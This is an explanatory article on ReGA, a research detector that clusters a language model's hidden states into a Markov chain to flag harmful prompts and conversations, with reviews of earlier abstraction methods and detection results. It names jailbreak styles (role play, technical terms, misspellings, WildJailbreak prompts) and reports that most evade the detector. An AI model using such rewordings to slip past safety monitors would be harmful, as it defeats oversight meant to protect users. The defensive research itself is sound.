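# ReGA: detecting harmful inputs to language models with an abstract model of their hidden states

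## ReGA and the model-abstraction research behind it

ReGA (Representation-Guided Abstraction) is a method for detecting harmful text in a user's messages to a large language model or in the model's replies. It compresses the model's internal activity into a few dozen states, records how safe text usually moves between them, and flags any prompt or conversation that scores below a threshold. Zeming Wei, Chengcan Wu and Meng Sun, all of the School of Mathematical Sciences at Peking University, posted the preprint on 2 June 2025. The software engineering conference FSE accepted a revised version on 24 March 2026, and the authors presented it in Montreal on 8 July 2026.

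The published version adds to the preprint an ablation (a test of each half of the safety score on its own), four worked cases, results for models of 13 and 14 billion parameters, and timings. The main results are the same in both versions. The detector's AUROC, a measure of how well a score separates two groups, is 0.975 for prompts and 0.985 for whole conversations.

### Hidden states, jailbreak prompts and AUROC

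A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer computes a vector, called its hidden state, that depends on all the text up to that point. In a typical open model, this vector contains several thousand numbers. People who use a model only through a chat window cannot see its hidden states, so ReGA is a tool for people who run the model themselves.

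Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but the refusals are easy to get around. A jailbreak prompt is a harmful request reworded so that the model will answer it, for instance by framing it as role play or replacing plain words with technical terms. Earlier research found that a model's hidden states often contain the information that a request is harmful even when the model answers it, and ReGA relies on this finding. Other defences use the same information differently. *InDe-LLM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), presented in the same Montreal session, isolates the harmful intention inside a disguised prompt and then alters the model's internal activity to push the model towards refusal. ReGA only classifies the input and does not change the hidden states.

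The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen safe input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector with an AUROC of 0.975 orders 39 out of 40 such pairs correctly on average. AUROC measures only ranking, but blocking inputs also requires a threshold, and a detector with an excellent AUROC can still do badly if that threshold is poorly chosen.

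### What abstraction means

In formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs mathematically, abstraction means replacing a system too large to analyse with a small state model that preserves the property of interest. A lift's software may have millions of configurations, but to check whether the doors can open while the lift is moving, the model only needs to track whether the lift is moving and whether the doors are open, which gives four states. If the model includes every change of state that the real system can make, even if it also includes some that the system can't, then a proof that the model never reaches "moving with doors open" holds for the real lift too.

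The relevant small models are finite automata and discrete-time Markov chains (DTMCs). A finite automaton has a finite set of states and rules for moving between them based on input symbols. A DTMC has no input symbols and gives a probability for each transition between states.

Researchers usually can't produce the proof for a neural network, because nobody can list everything a large network might do. Instead, they run the network on sample inputs and build the small model from what they observe. That model may still help them spot odd behaviour, but only experiments can show whether it does.

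### Weighted automata from recurrent networks

Wei and Sun began with recurrent neural networks, a standard design for text before the transformers used in today's language models. A recurrent network processes text one word at a time and updates a hidden state at each word. It works like a state machine, except that its states form a continuum. Researchers have tried to turn such networks into finite automata since the early 1990s, and by 2022 they had two families of methods. Exact learning algorithms recover an automaton by querying the network systematically. They work well on small artificial languages but require too much computation for English. Clustering methods work on real text but approximate the network less faithfully. Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022) set out to improve the clustering methods in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*.

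They ran a trained network over its training sentences and recorded the probability it gave each label after every word, such as 70% toxic and 30% harmless. They then grouped these outputs into clusters using k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of groups around group centres, and treated each cluster as a state. For each word in the vocabulary, they counted how often it took the network from cluster i to cluster j, and divided by the total count for that word from cluster i to get a probability. The result is a weighted finite automaton with one matrix of transition probabilities per word. It classifies a sentence by starting at the initial state, multiplying by each word's matrix in order, and using the resulting weights to combine the cluster centres.

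The trouble is that most words are rare. By Zipf's law, the i-th most common word makes up a share of roughly (1/i) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) of a text, where m is the size of the vocabulary, and the sum in the denominator is close to ln m. Setting i = m/2 gives the number of times the median word occurs in a text of N words:

t ≈ 2N / (m ln m)

The news dataset in the experiments has N = 205,927 and m = 20,317. Since ln m is about 9.92, the estimate is 411,854 / 201,528, or about 2 occurrences. A word's matrix in that experiment has about 40 rows, one for each state the network might be in when the word arrives, so two occurrences can fill at most two rows.

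Wei and colleagues filled each missing row with a weighted average of two parts. The first, with weight β (0.3 in the experiments), is based on the transitions that followed the same word in other states, and states with nearby centres count for more. The second, with weight 1 − β, keeps the automaton in its current state, since many words hardly change the network's output. In their worked example, the automaton read a word four times in state 1, moving to state 2 three times and staying in state 1 once. It read the word twice in state 2, moving to state 1 once and staying in state 2 once. It never read the word in state 3. If state 1 counts double because it lies closer to state 3, the pooled counts are 3 for state 1 and 7 for state 2. With β = 0.5, the missing row for state 3 then gives probabilities of 0.15 for moving to state 1, 0.35 for moving to state 2 and 0.5 for staying in state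 3.

Two further steps helped a little. The authors adjusted every matrix to give the automaton some chance of staying in its current state, so that earlier words in a sentence keep their influence. They also ran the network on extra sentences in which synonyms or an "unknown word" token replaced some words. They tested the method on two networks, one that sorts news titles into seven topics and one that flags toxic comments from Wikipedia's talk pages. The table gives the share of test sentences for which the automaton and the network chose the same label.

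| Treatment of missing rows | News topics | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Left at zero | 26% | 57% |
| Filled uniformly (the plain baseline) | 60% | 86% |
| Filled uniformly, plus both further steps | 76% | 91% |
| Borrowed from similar states | 80% | 91% |
| Borrowed from similar states, plus both further steps | 84% | 94% |

The full method agrees with the network 84% of the time on news and 94% on toxic comments, against 60% and 86% for the baseline. Only part of that gain comes from the borrowing, because the further steps also improve the baseline. In a like-for-like comparison, borrowing adds 8 percentage points on news and 3 on toxic comments. These figures measure agreement with the networks rather than accuracy, and the networks themselves were 81% accurate on news and 90% on toxic comments.

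*Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Language Tasks* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends this work and appeared in a journal in 2024. It reports the same agreement figures and adds a test in which increasing the number of clusters from 10 to 50 steadily worsened the results of the two simpler ways of filling rows, because more states leave more rows empty. It also shows that the stay-put step made the automaton's labels match the network's more often, but made the probabilities behind them match less well. Wei, Zhang and colleagues also flattened each word's matrix into a single vector and used it as a word embedding, a numerical representation in which two words lie close together if they change the network's state in the same way.

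### DeepStellar and the Markov chain

The news automaton has a separate matrix for each word. With 40 states and 20,317 words, that makes about 32.5 million entries to estimate from some 206,000 observed transitions. A Markov chain pools the counts over all words, so it has 1,600 entries and well over a hundred observations for each on average. However, it doesn't record which word caused each transition. Wei and colleagues chose a Markov chain over an automaton for ReGA because a language model's vocabulary is so large.

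Du, Xie and colleagues had already used Markov chains for a similar purpose in their 2019 paper *DeepStellar*, to detect adversarial inputs to recurrent networks. These are images or recordings that someone has altered too slightly for people to notice, in order to make the network give a wrong output. The researchers ran the network on its training data and collected the hidden states. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, to reduce each hidden state to its first k components. They divided each of these k directions into m equal intervals, and each cell of the resulting grid became an abstract state. The probability of a transition from one abstract state to another is the fraction of steps out of the first that lead to the second. In their example, every step out of one state leads to the same successor, so that transition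 has probability 1, while another state has four successors with probability 1/4 each.

DeepStellar judges a new input by comparing it with reference inputs that received the same prediction. For an image of a digit, the references are training images with that label. For a recording, the reference is a clean text-to-speech version of the network's transcript. Overlap is the number of abstract states that both inputs visit divided by the number that at least one visits, and it is calculated the same way for transitions. The recordings "this book is about science" and "this book is about literature" overlap by 0.71 on states and 0.64 on transitions. An ordinary input tends to overlap heavily with its references and an adversarial one much less, and DeepStellar uses a simple linear classifier to tell them apart. This test does not use the transition probabilities, whereas ReGA includes them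 directly in its score.

DeepStellar's best AUROC was 0.89 on speech and, depending on the attack, between 0.93 and 0.97 on one of its image networks. These figures depend heavily on the grid. On speech, three directions with ten intervals each gave 595 occupied states and the best result. Eighty intervals each gave 183,724 states and an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing, but the same setting produced the 0.97 on images. A finer grid keeps more detail, but past some point hardly any two inputs share a cell, so there is almost no overlap to measure. Du and colleagues give no rule for choosing the grid size in advance.

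### LUNA and the problem of too many states

In *LUNA*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2023) applied the same approach to large language models. The paper appeared in a software engineering journal in 2024, and its corresponding author, Lei Ma, was also a corresponding author of DeepStellar. Large language models produce far more hidden-state values than the networks studied earlier. For a single token, the 32 layers of the open model Llama-7b together produce 131,072 numbers.

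The theory also fits transformers less well than recurrent networks. In a recurrent network, the current hidden state and the next word fully determine the next hidden state. A transformer draws on all the earlier text at every token, so the hidden state of one layer at one token leaves out much of what determines the next one. A Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one, therefore describes a transformer only roughly.

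Song and colleagues reduced the hidden states with PCA and tried both a grid like DeepStellar's and clustering to partition the reduced space. They then tried fitting both a DTMC and a hidden Markov model, which adds a layer of unobserved states. On every task, the five best settings all used a DTMC.

So far the abstract model describes behaviour but not its quality. A step called "semantics binding" gives each abstract state the average quality score of the hidden states inside it. For truthfulness, the quality score reflects whether the model's answer is true, and a new answer gets the mean score along its path. In one example, a model answers that water vapour is denser than air. The path scores 0.04 and enters a state with a very low score at the word "denser". For adversarial inputs, the score is the transition probability itself, so text that produces unusual transitions gets a low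 score. ReGA has a counterpart to each of these. Its state score depends on the mix of safe and harmful examples in the abstract states that a text visits, and its transition score depends on how common the steps between those states are in safe text. It adds the two together to get its safety score.

The evaluation covered three language models and 180 combinations of settings, and took more than 6,300 hours of processor time. Song and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.83 for detecting adversarial attacks, which comes from the best single setting on one model, Alpaca-7b. Among the settings that showed a statistically significant difference between normal and adversarial text, the mean AUROC was 0.59, only a little better than guessing. The best setting used a ten-dimensional grid with more than a hundred billion cells, nearly all of which must have been empty.

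Wei and colleagues criticize LUNA on this point, writing that it needs from hundreds to millions of abstract states to be effective, while ReGA uses between 8 and 64. They attribute this to LUNA's general-purpose design, since the space of hidden states is too large for one small model to capture everything that bears on trustworthiness. The criticism is fair for adversarial attacks, where the five best settings on each model were all grids with at least 3,375 cells. It is less fair for other tasks, where some of LUNA's best results came from abstract models with sizes not far from ReGA's 64 states. On Llama 2, LUNA's best result for spotting text in an unfamiliar style, 0.85, came from an abstract model with 200 clusters, and on Alpaca, a grid of 125 cells tied for first place on truthfulness.

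The two methods differ more sharply in the inputs they cluster. LUNA's clustered versions keep between 512 and 2,048 PCA components of the hidden states. ReGA keeps eight by default, and derives them from a dataset of safe and harmful examples. This approach comes from representation engineering, which looks for directions in hidden-state space that correspond to a concept such as honesty. A method used only for safety can therefore discard most of that space before building its abstract states.

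### The collaboration between Wei and Sun

Sun's work on the subject predates Wei's. In 2021 Sun published a method for extracting weighted automata with Xiyue Zhang, who later co-authored both automata papers with Wei, and four of the researchers who developed DeepStellar. When that method encountered a word it had not seen in a given state, it searched for a synonym, which slowed it down in use. The row filling in the 2022 paper handles these cases beforehand. Wei was lead author and Sun corresponding author on both that paper and its extended version. According to a personal homepage, Wei was an undergraduate at Peking University in mid-2025 and had spent autumn 2023 as a visiting student at UC Berkeley.

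Their joint work then moved to language models. Yihao Zhang, who had joined them for the extended automata paper, led *Adversarial Representation Engineering* (2024), which presents a general framework for editing language models. Following that paper, the ReGA experiments train a small neural classifier on hidden states and use it as one of the detectors to compare with ReGA. Chengcan Wu led *Mitigating Fine-tuning Risks in LLMs via Safety-Aware Probing Optimization* (May 2025), which is about keeping a model safe when someone trains it further on new data. It came out a month before ReGA.

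## Building the abstract model from hidden states

ReGA needs a separate abstract model for each language model it protects, because hidden states from different language models are not comparable. Building an abstract model requires a few hundred labelled texts, one layer's hidden states and two standard statistical methods, PCA and k-means.

### The contrastive dataset

Wei and colleagues start from a contrastive dataset, a labelled collection of safe and harmful text. Its four subsets are safe prompts, harmful prompts, safe conversations and harmful conversations, because ReGA has to judge both prompts on their own and whole conversations. The safe subsets come from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions and answers that Stanford researchers released in 2023. For example, "What are the three primary colors?" is a safe prompt, and the same question followed by its answer is a safe conversation.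 The harmful subsets come from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that researchers use to test attacks on language models.

The default is 256 safe and 64 harmful items at each level, so the dataset has 2 × (256 + 64) = 640 items. Wei and colleagues use more safe items because safe text is more varied. The harmful conversations may contain little harmful content beyond the request and the willingness to help. In the printed example, a user asks for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities, and the reply is one line announcing the script, without any code.

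### The choice of layer

For each item the language model processes, ReGA takes the middle layer's hidden state at the end of the text. In a model with 32 layers, such as Llama-7b, that is layer 16, and the hidden state has 4,096 numbers. Wei and colleagues argue that early layers contain only low-level features of the text, while in late layers, whether the model will refuse may already be settled. *Jailbreak Antidote* (2024) plots hidden states layer by layer and supports the point about early layers. At layer 4, harmless and harmful prompts are mixed together. In deeper layers they form separate clusters, and jailbreak prompts lie between the two.

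Wei and colleagues also directly compared versions of ReGA built from different layers. The table shows each version's AUROC for prompts. The average covers all six models in the study.

| Model | First layer | One quarter | Middle | Three quarters | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 0.820 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.959 | 0.889 |
| Llama | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| Qwen | 0.500 | 0.982 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
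| Average of six | 0.632 | 0.876 | 0.975 | 0.965 | 0.930 |

The first layer is clearly a bad choice. Its AUROC on Llama and Qwen is exactly 0.500, the same as a detector that gives every input the same score. The middle layer has the best average, but the case for choosing it over the remaining layers is weaker, since Vicuna does marginally better at the one-quarter layer and Qwen at the last. Wei and colleagues recommend the middle layer because it is a safe default that saves users from searching for the best one.

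### Finding the safety representations

The next step uses PCA to reduce the 4,096 numbers to eight. Wei and colleagues keep the K = 8 directions along which the 640 hidden states vary most and call them safety representations. If h(x) is the hidden state after the model has read text x, then

r₁, …, r_K = top K principal components of { h(x) : x in the contrastive dataset }

This calculation does not use the labels, so Wei and colleagues' description of the resulting directions as the most prominent ones for telling safe inputs from harmful ones needs qualifying. So does their statement that they follow the conventions of representation engineering.

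In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues arrange their examples in pairs, subtract one hidden state in each pair from the other, and scale each difference to length one. They then apply PCA to these differences and keep the first principal component. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the same method. It works best when the two texts in a pair differ only in the concept of interest. If that concept is honesty, for example, subtraction removes the shared topic and wording and leaves mostly honesty. ReGA's formula pools the hidden states without subtraction, so all the variation in topic, wording and length remains.

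A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Safe items make up 80% of the dataset and harmful items 20%. Along any direction, the total variance is

variance within the two groups + 0.8 × 0.2 × d²

where d is the distance between the average safe and the average harmful hidden state along that direction. Suppose that along one direction the averages lie 5 units apart and the variance within each group is 1. That direction separates the groups almost perfectly, and its total variance is 1 + 0.16 × 25 = 5. Now suppose that hidden states also vary by topic along another direction, with a variance of 9 and no difference between safe and harmful. PCA ranks the useless direction first.

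Prompts and conversations each make up half of the dataset, so the multiplier for the contrast between them is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, larger than the 0.16 for the contrast between safe and harmful inputs. One of the eight "safety" directions could therefore easily reflect whether the assistant has answered yet.

Keeping eight directions protects well against this. In the example above, a method that kept one direction would miss the safety contrast, whereas ReGA would keep both directions. ReGA also departs less from the convention than it first seems to. Zou and colleagues report that random pairs often work well enough, and subtracting two randomly drawn items doubles the variance in every direction, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Apart from the scaling step, PCA on random pairs therefore finds much the same directions as PCA on the pooled hidden states. ReGA does give up the benefit of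 closely matched pairs, but Alpaca and AdvBench don't contain any.

Whether pooled PCA finds the safety contrast has to be tested. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) pooled harmful and harmless queries, with and without added safety instructions, and found that a straight line could separate the harmful queries from the harmless ones on a plot of the first two components.

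PCA has a poorer record on concepts in general. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of detecting 500 concepts per test in the hidden states of two Gemma models. Subtracting the average hidden state of texts without the concept from that of texts with it was among the best methods, and both PCA and the paired version of Zou and colleagues trailed well behind. The comparison fitted PCA only to texts containing the concept and kept a single direction, so it doesn't test ReGA directly. But it raises the question of why ReGA doesn't use its labels at this step. Subtracting averages takes almost no compute and directly targets the contrast between the labeled groups.

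The omission does little to worsen detection, at least on Vicuna. With only the top two directions and 32 abstract states, ReGA reaches an AUROC of 0.999 for prompts, so the contrast between Alpaca and AdvBench must show up in those two directions. Some of that contrast may have nothing to do with harm, because PCA responds to any systematic difference between the datasets, including phrasing and length.

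### From concrete states to a transition matrix

Projecting a hidden state onto the eight safety representations gives eight numbers, which Wei and colleagues call the concrete state:

s(x) = (r₁ · h(x), r₂ · h(x), …, r_K · h(x))

K-means then groups the concrete states of the 640 items into N = 32 clusters, with an average of 20 items per cluster. Each cluster is an abstract state. A new hidden state belongs to the cluster with the nearest centre.

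To follow a text through the abstract model, ReGA repeats the projection after every token. A question of eight tokens becomes a path of eight abstract states with seven steps between them. As the formulas are written, k-means learns the clusters from hidden states at the ends of texts, but most abstract states in a path come from hidden states in the middle of a sentence. ReGA assigns each of these hidden states to the nearest cluster, even if it resembles none of the clusters. The safety score uses only the last few abstract states, which should limit the effect of this slight mismatch.

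The transition matrix comes from counting. Let t(i, j) be the number of times that safe text moves from abstract state i to abstract state j in one token. Then

T[i, j] = t(i, j) / (t(i, 1) + t(i, 2) + … + t(i, N))

If 50 of the 200 steps from state 3 in safe text lead to state 7, T[3, 7] is 0.25. Staying in the same state for another token also counts as a step.

The matrix has 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries and is used for every token, whereas an automaton would need a separate matrix for each token. The hidden state after a token depends on that token, so ignoring which token caused a step doesn't discard all information about it. A phrase that makes a prompt harmful can still affect the path by moving the text into a different cluster.

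Wei and colleagues use harmful text to help determine the directions and the clusters, but they leave it out of the transition counts so that the matrix describes safe text and an unusual transition counts as a warning. If they included harmful text, transitions that are common in harmful prompts would look normal. Leaving it out also means that they don't need to collect examples of every kind of attack. The drawback is that "normal" means normal for Alpaca, a curated set of instructions, and harmless text in an unfamiliar style can also produce transitions that are rare in Alpaca.

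### How much the settings matter

Wei and colleagues varied the number of directions and abstract states on one model, Vicuna. The table gives the AUROC for prompts.

| Abstract states (N) | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.988 | 0.991 | 0.926 | 0.956 |
| 16 | 0.991 | 0.987 | 0.993 | 0.870 |
| 32 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.986 |
| 64 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.987 |

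They conclude that extra directions add noise when there are few abstract states, and that more states make up for it. The low scores are consistent with this, since they all occur with many directions and few states. The worst, 0.870, is at 16 directions and 16 states. Most of the other differences are too small to interpret, because K-means starts from randomly chosen centres and can produce different clusters from the same data. In five runs with the default settings on Vicuna, the AUROC ranged from 0.965 to 1.000, with a mean of 0.983. Thirteen of the sixteen entries in the table lie within that range. The default configuration scores 0.983, 0.996 and 0.992 on Vicuna in three different tests in the paper.

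Wei and colleagues also varied the amount of training data, using between 32 and 128 harmful items and between 128 and 1,024 safe ones, counting prompts and conversations together. The AUROC for prompts ranged from 0.964 to 0.996. It varied almost exactly as much between runs with identical settings, so these differences may be due to chance. The lowest score came from the most lopsided mixture, 32 harmful items to 1,024 safe ones. They recommend four safe items for each harmful one. That ratio does well in their table, but so do several others, and one run per setting isn't enough to show that it is better.

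Vicuna was an unlucky choice for these tests, because differences of half a percentage point would have been large enough to be meaningful on Llama or Qwen. The five k-means runs on Llama gave scores between 0.995 and 0.997, and Qwen's scores were about as steady.

The last test changed the source of the contrastive dataset and included all three models. Replacing AdvBench with JailbreakBench, another collection of harmful requests, barely changed the average AUROC for prompts, from 0.992 to 0.991. Replacing Alpaca with Chat 1M, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, lowered it to 0.977. On Vicuna the drop, from 0.983 to 0.967, is within the range of the five runs. On Llama the score fell from 0.996 to 0.978 and on Qwen from 0.998 to 0.987, far more than k-means alone would explain. Wei and colleagues attribute the decline to Chat 1M being more diverse and noisier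 than Alpaca, which seems likely. The decline is small, but a deployed detector has to treat real conversations as normal.

These tests support the claim that ReGA doesn't need careful tuning as long as it uses a layer near the middle and enough abstract states, but they don't identify a best setting.

### What ReGA keeps from formal methods

Like earlier work on model abstraction, ReGA uses a finite set of states to stand in for a larger system and calculates transition probabilities by counting. The model of the lift is guaranteed to include every change of state that the real system can make, whereas ReGA's matrix includes only the steps that occurred in the 512 safe texts of the contrastive dataset. A zero in the matrix means that the step did not occur in any of those texts, but it may well occur in the next one the language model processes.

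The clusters are also inexact, because two texts can end in the same cluster and have very different continuations, but the chain assigns them the same probabilities for the next step. ReGA's chain also omits the initial state, which Song and colleagues include in their definition for LUNA. Without an initial state, ReGA's chain can give the probability of a step but not of a whole text.

Formal analysis of the chain could give, for example, the probability that a text in a mostly safe cluster reaches a mostly harmful one within ten tokens. With 32 states, the calculation would be almost instant. But the result would describe the safe texts used for the counts and prove nothing about what the language model does with other text. Wei and colleagues don't attempt any such analysis. They place ReGA among methods that target a specific property of a network without trying to simulate all of it,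 which is a reasonable aim for a detector. The only evidence for the abstraction is therefore how well the detector works.

Song and colleagues tested their abstract models somewhat more thoroughly than Wei and colleagues, who evaluate theirs only by its detection results. Before using a model, Song and colleagues measured its coverage, meaning how many of the states and transitions in test data it already contained, and how its labels changed when the hidden states changed slightly. These measurements on samples don't prove that an abstraction is good, but they can reveal a poor one before anyone relies on it.

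Wei and colleagues also list interpretability among ReGA's advantages, because a user can trace any score back to particular clusters and steps. This is useful because the user can see at which token a prompt moved into a cluster of mostly harmful examples, which a neural classifier that outputs a single number doesn't show. They also suggest that each of the eight numbers in a concrete state measures the activation of a specific safety concept, but nothing in the construction ensures that. PCA returns unlabelled directions, and a direction of high variance can mix several concepts or reflect none that a person would recognise. They concede in the published paper that the clusters may not be directly human-readable.

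A user can see which cluster lowered the score, but not what that cluster represents. Each cluster has about 20 training items, so an obvious first step would be to read them. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers an example of a more systematic test. It also divides hidden-state space into regions, then uses labelled examples to pick the region that best detects each of 500 named concepts, and reaches a mean AUROC of 0.937 on new text. Wei and colleagues report no comparable test for ReGA's clusters, which are labelled only with their shares of safe and harmful examples.

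## How well ReGA detects harmful inputs

Wei and colleagues tested ReGA on six open models of about 7 billion parameters each: Vicuna, Llama 2, Qwen, Mistral, Koala and Baichuan 2. Most date from 2023 and are old by late-2026 standards. The tests used held-out text from Alpaca and AdvBench, text from other datasets, harmful requests sorted by category, and jailbreak prompts.

AUROC requires both safe and harmful inputs. Most of the other datasets contain only one kind, so for those the paper reports the share of inputs classified correctly at two thresholds, MCA and MFP. MCA is the threshold that classifies the contrastive dataset most accurately. MFP is the lowest score of any safe input in that dataset, and is usually more lenient. The detection rates in this table are averages at the MCA threshold.

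| Model | AUROC, prompts | AUROC, conversations | Detection, other harmful datasets | Detection, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 0.983 | 0.984 | 94% | 49% |
| Llama 2 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 93% | 51% |
| Qwen | 0.998 | 1.000 | 100% | 46% |
| Mistral | 0.998 | 1.000 | 92% | 40% |
| Koala | 0.890 | 0.925 | 53% | 7% |
| Baichuan 2 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 91% | 18% |
| Average | 0.975 | 0.985 | 87% | 35% |

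### Held-out text from Alpaca and AdvBench

On text from the datasets used to build it, ReGA separates safe from harmful inputs almost perfectly for every model except Koala. Without Koala, the average AUROC for prompts would be 0.992. Wei and colleagues attribute the weak result to Koala's limited capacity to represent concepts such as safety. They note that Koala ranks low on a public leaderboard of chatbot ability, although it isn't the worst of the six models at refusing harmful requests. Their explanation is plausible, but they fitted it to a single model.

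ReGA seems to work about as well on models with 13 or 14 billion parameters as on those with 7 billion, using the same settings. For prompts, the paper reports AUROCs of 0.980 on Vicuna-13B, 0.992 on Llama-13B and 0.995 on Qwen-14B, all slightly lower than for the smaller versions. For conversations, only Vicuna improved, from 0.984 to 0.990. The paper concludes that larger models may encode safety concepts more prominently, but the differences are tiny, and larger models should have done better if ability mattered that much.

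The held-out test is also easy. Wei and colleagues describe sampling 1,000 test examples from the rest of each dataset, but AdvBench has only about 500 requests, so its test set must contain fewer than 1,000 distinct harmful prompts. The harmful replies in AdvBench do little more than promise to help, so the conversation results are weak evidence that ReGA can recognise a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question.

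### Other datasets and kinds of harm

A better test is to use inputs from datasets that ReGA was not built on. The next table gives the detection rate for each source of harmful prompts or conversations, averaged over the six models. RepE-Harmful is a set of harmful prompts from Zou and colleagues' work on representation engineering. The last four rows cover jailbreak prompts.

| Harmful inputs | MCA threshold | MFP threshold |
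|---|---|---|
| RepE-Harmful | 93% | 91% |
| JailbreakBench, conversations | 89% | 84% |
| JailbreakBench, prompts | 85% | 82% |
| HarmBench | 81% | 74% |
| Role play | 48% | 38% |
| Technical terms | 40% | 32% |
| Misspellings | 40% | 29% |
| WildJailbreak | 14% | 9% |

The average for the first four rows is 87% at the MCA threshold and 83% at the MFP threshold. On four sets of ordinary prompts and conversations, the average false alarm rate was about 3% at the MCA threshold and 1% at the MFP threshold. These are good results for a detector built from 640 examples. But at the MCA threshold, the Qwen version flagged 19% of one set of safe prompts, compared with 1% at the MFP threshold. ReGA also missed almost half of the harmful inputs in Koala.

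Detection also depends on the kind of harm. Wei and colleagues tested ReGA on the four categories of SorryBench, a benchmark for whether models refuse unsafe requests. ReGA caught 76% of requests on potentially inappropriate topics, 72% for hate speech, 47% for help with crimes or torts, and 36% for potentially unqualified advice. Wei and colleagues don't specify the threshold they used.

The low figure for unqualified advice is the least worrying, since people disagree about whether a model should refuse such requests at all. The figure for crimes is more worrying because ReGA misses about half of these requests, even though the harmful half of its contrastive dataset comes from AdvBench, where many requests are for help with crimes such as hacking and theft. This suggests that ReGA has learned something narrower than the category. Wei and colleagues suggest that ReGA does best on hate speech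 and inappropriate topics because these are closer to the safety concepts it extracts from the dataset, but the dataset covers crimes well too.

### Jailbreak prompts

ReGA missed most jailbreak prompts, which contradicts the abstract's claim that it "exhibits robustness to real-world attacks". Averaged over the four sources, it caught 35% at the MCA threshold and 27% at the MFP threshold. On WildJailbreak, a diverse collection of complex jailbreak prompts, it caught 14% and 9%. For Koala and Baichuan 2, it caught 1% of WildJailbreak prompts, roughly the same rate at which it flags ordinary text on those models.

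The results section makes weaker claims than the abstract. It reports accuracy of nearly 50% for most models at the MCA threshold and describes performance on WildJailbreak as "relatively weak". It also describes detection of psychological tricks and role play as strong, although the relevant average is 48%. The experiment description lists authority endorsement in place of role play, so it is unclear which of the two attacks the 48% measures.

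A detector is most useful when the model wouldn't refuse a harmful request itself, and jailbreak prompts are designed to prevent refusals. Detecting plain harmful requests still matters for models with weak safety training. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that Mistral complies with 46.3% of the plain requests in HarmBench, and ReGA catches 86% of HarmBench on that model. They don't report how many of the jailbreak prompts that ReGA missed would have produced a harmful answer. The misses would matter less if the models refused most of those prompts anyway.

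ReGA attributes the drop to rewording, which it says weakens the safety concepts in the hidden states. This fits the plots in *Jailbreak Antidote*, where jailbreak prompts lie between the harmless and harmful clusters. In that case, a stricter threshold would catch more of them but also raise more false alarms. An AUROC for jailbreak prompts against ordinary chats would summarise this trade-off. The paper does not report one, although its authors had the data to calculate it.

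### Comparison with four other detectors

Wei and colleagues compared ReGA with four alternatives: a three-layer neural classifier trained on hidden states from the contrastive dataset, a general-purpose abstract model in the style of LUNA, the target model prompted to judge whether an input is safe, and a perplexity filter, which flags text that the model assigns a low probability. The table gives averages over the six models, using the MCA threshold for detectors that have one.

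| Detector | HarmBench detected | False alarms on Chat 1M | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReGA | 81% | 3% | 0.01 |
| Neural classifier | 56% | 1% | 0.01 |
| LUNA-style model | 21% | 13% | 0.01 |
| Target model as judge | 50% | 36% | 2.86 |
| Perplexity filter | 4% | 11% | 0.01 |

ReGA has the highest detection rate by a wide margin, but the neural classifier raises slightly fewer false alarms. At its MFP threshold, ReGA catches 74% of HarmBench requests with 2% false alarms, which still looks better than the classifier's 56% with 1%. ReGA's lead might shrink if both detectors had the same false alarm rate, and the paper doesn't report AUROC for the alternatives, which would settle this. On Mistral, the classifier detects more harmful requests than ReGA (89% against 86%) and raises fewer false alarms.

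The ReGA paper argues that the classifier does worse because it looks at single hidden states and ignores the transitions between them. Running ReGA on HarmBench without its transition score would test this, but the paper's ablation covers only held-out Alpaca and AdvBench text. The classifier may also be a weak example of its kind. Training it took 831 seconds, which is surprisingly long for ten passes over a few hundred examples, while building ReGA took 42 seconds.

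The judge's results varied widely across the six models, which its average doesn't show. It detected more of HarmBench than ReGA on three of them: Vicuna (89% against 88%), Mistral (94% against 86%) and Koala (99% against 43%). But on those models it also flagged 60%, 20% and 69% of ordinary chats. With Qwen as the judge, it flagged only 4% of HarmBench and no ordinary chats. Several of these models were poor judges because they gave nearly the same verdict whatever the input.

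Newer models are much better at judging whether prompts are safe. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked three models released in 2024 and 2025 to do this. The models correctly judged 96.5% to 99.5% of the harmful prompts from HarmBench, and at least 99.8% of the harmless prompts from Alpaca and a similar dataset, Dolly. ReGA's accuracy advantage over a judge may therefore be limited to the older models in its evaluation.

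Its speed advantage is more durable. The target model computes its hidden states anyway as it reads a prompt, so ReGA adds only a projection and a few look-ups, while a judge must read the text again and write a verdict. The gap depends on how much the judge writes. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a judge that writes only four tokens needs about four times as much computation as a detector that reads hidden states. That is far less than the 286-fold difference in running time in ReGA's comparison.

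The evaluation doesn't include a dedicated guard model, meaning a language model trained to classify unsafe text, although Llama Guard had been available since 2023. It also lacks a linear probe, the simplest trained classifier of hidden states, which draws a single flat boundary between harmful and harmless inputs. Nor does it include a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound harmful. The paper's main evidence on such prompts is one example, a question about singing a song "without drawing attention", which ReGA correctly classifies as safe.

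### Harmful meaning or familiar phrasing

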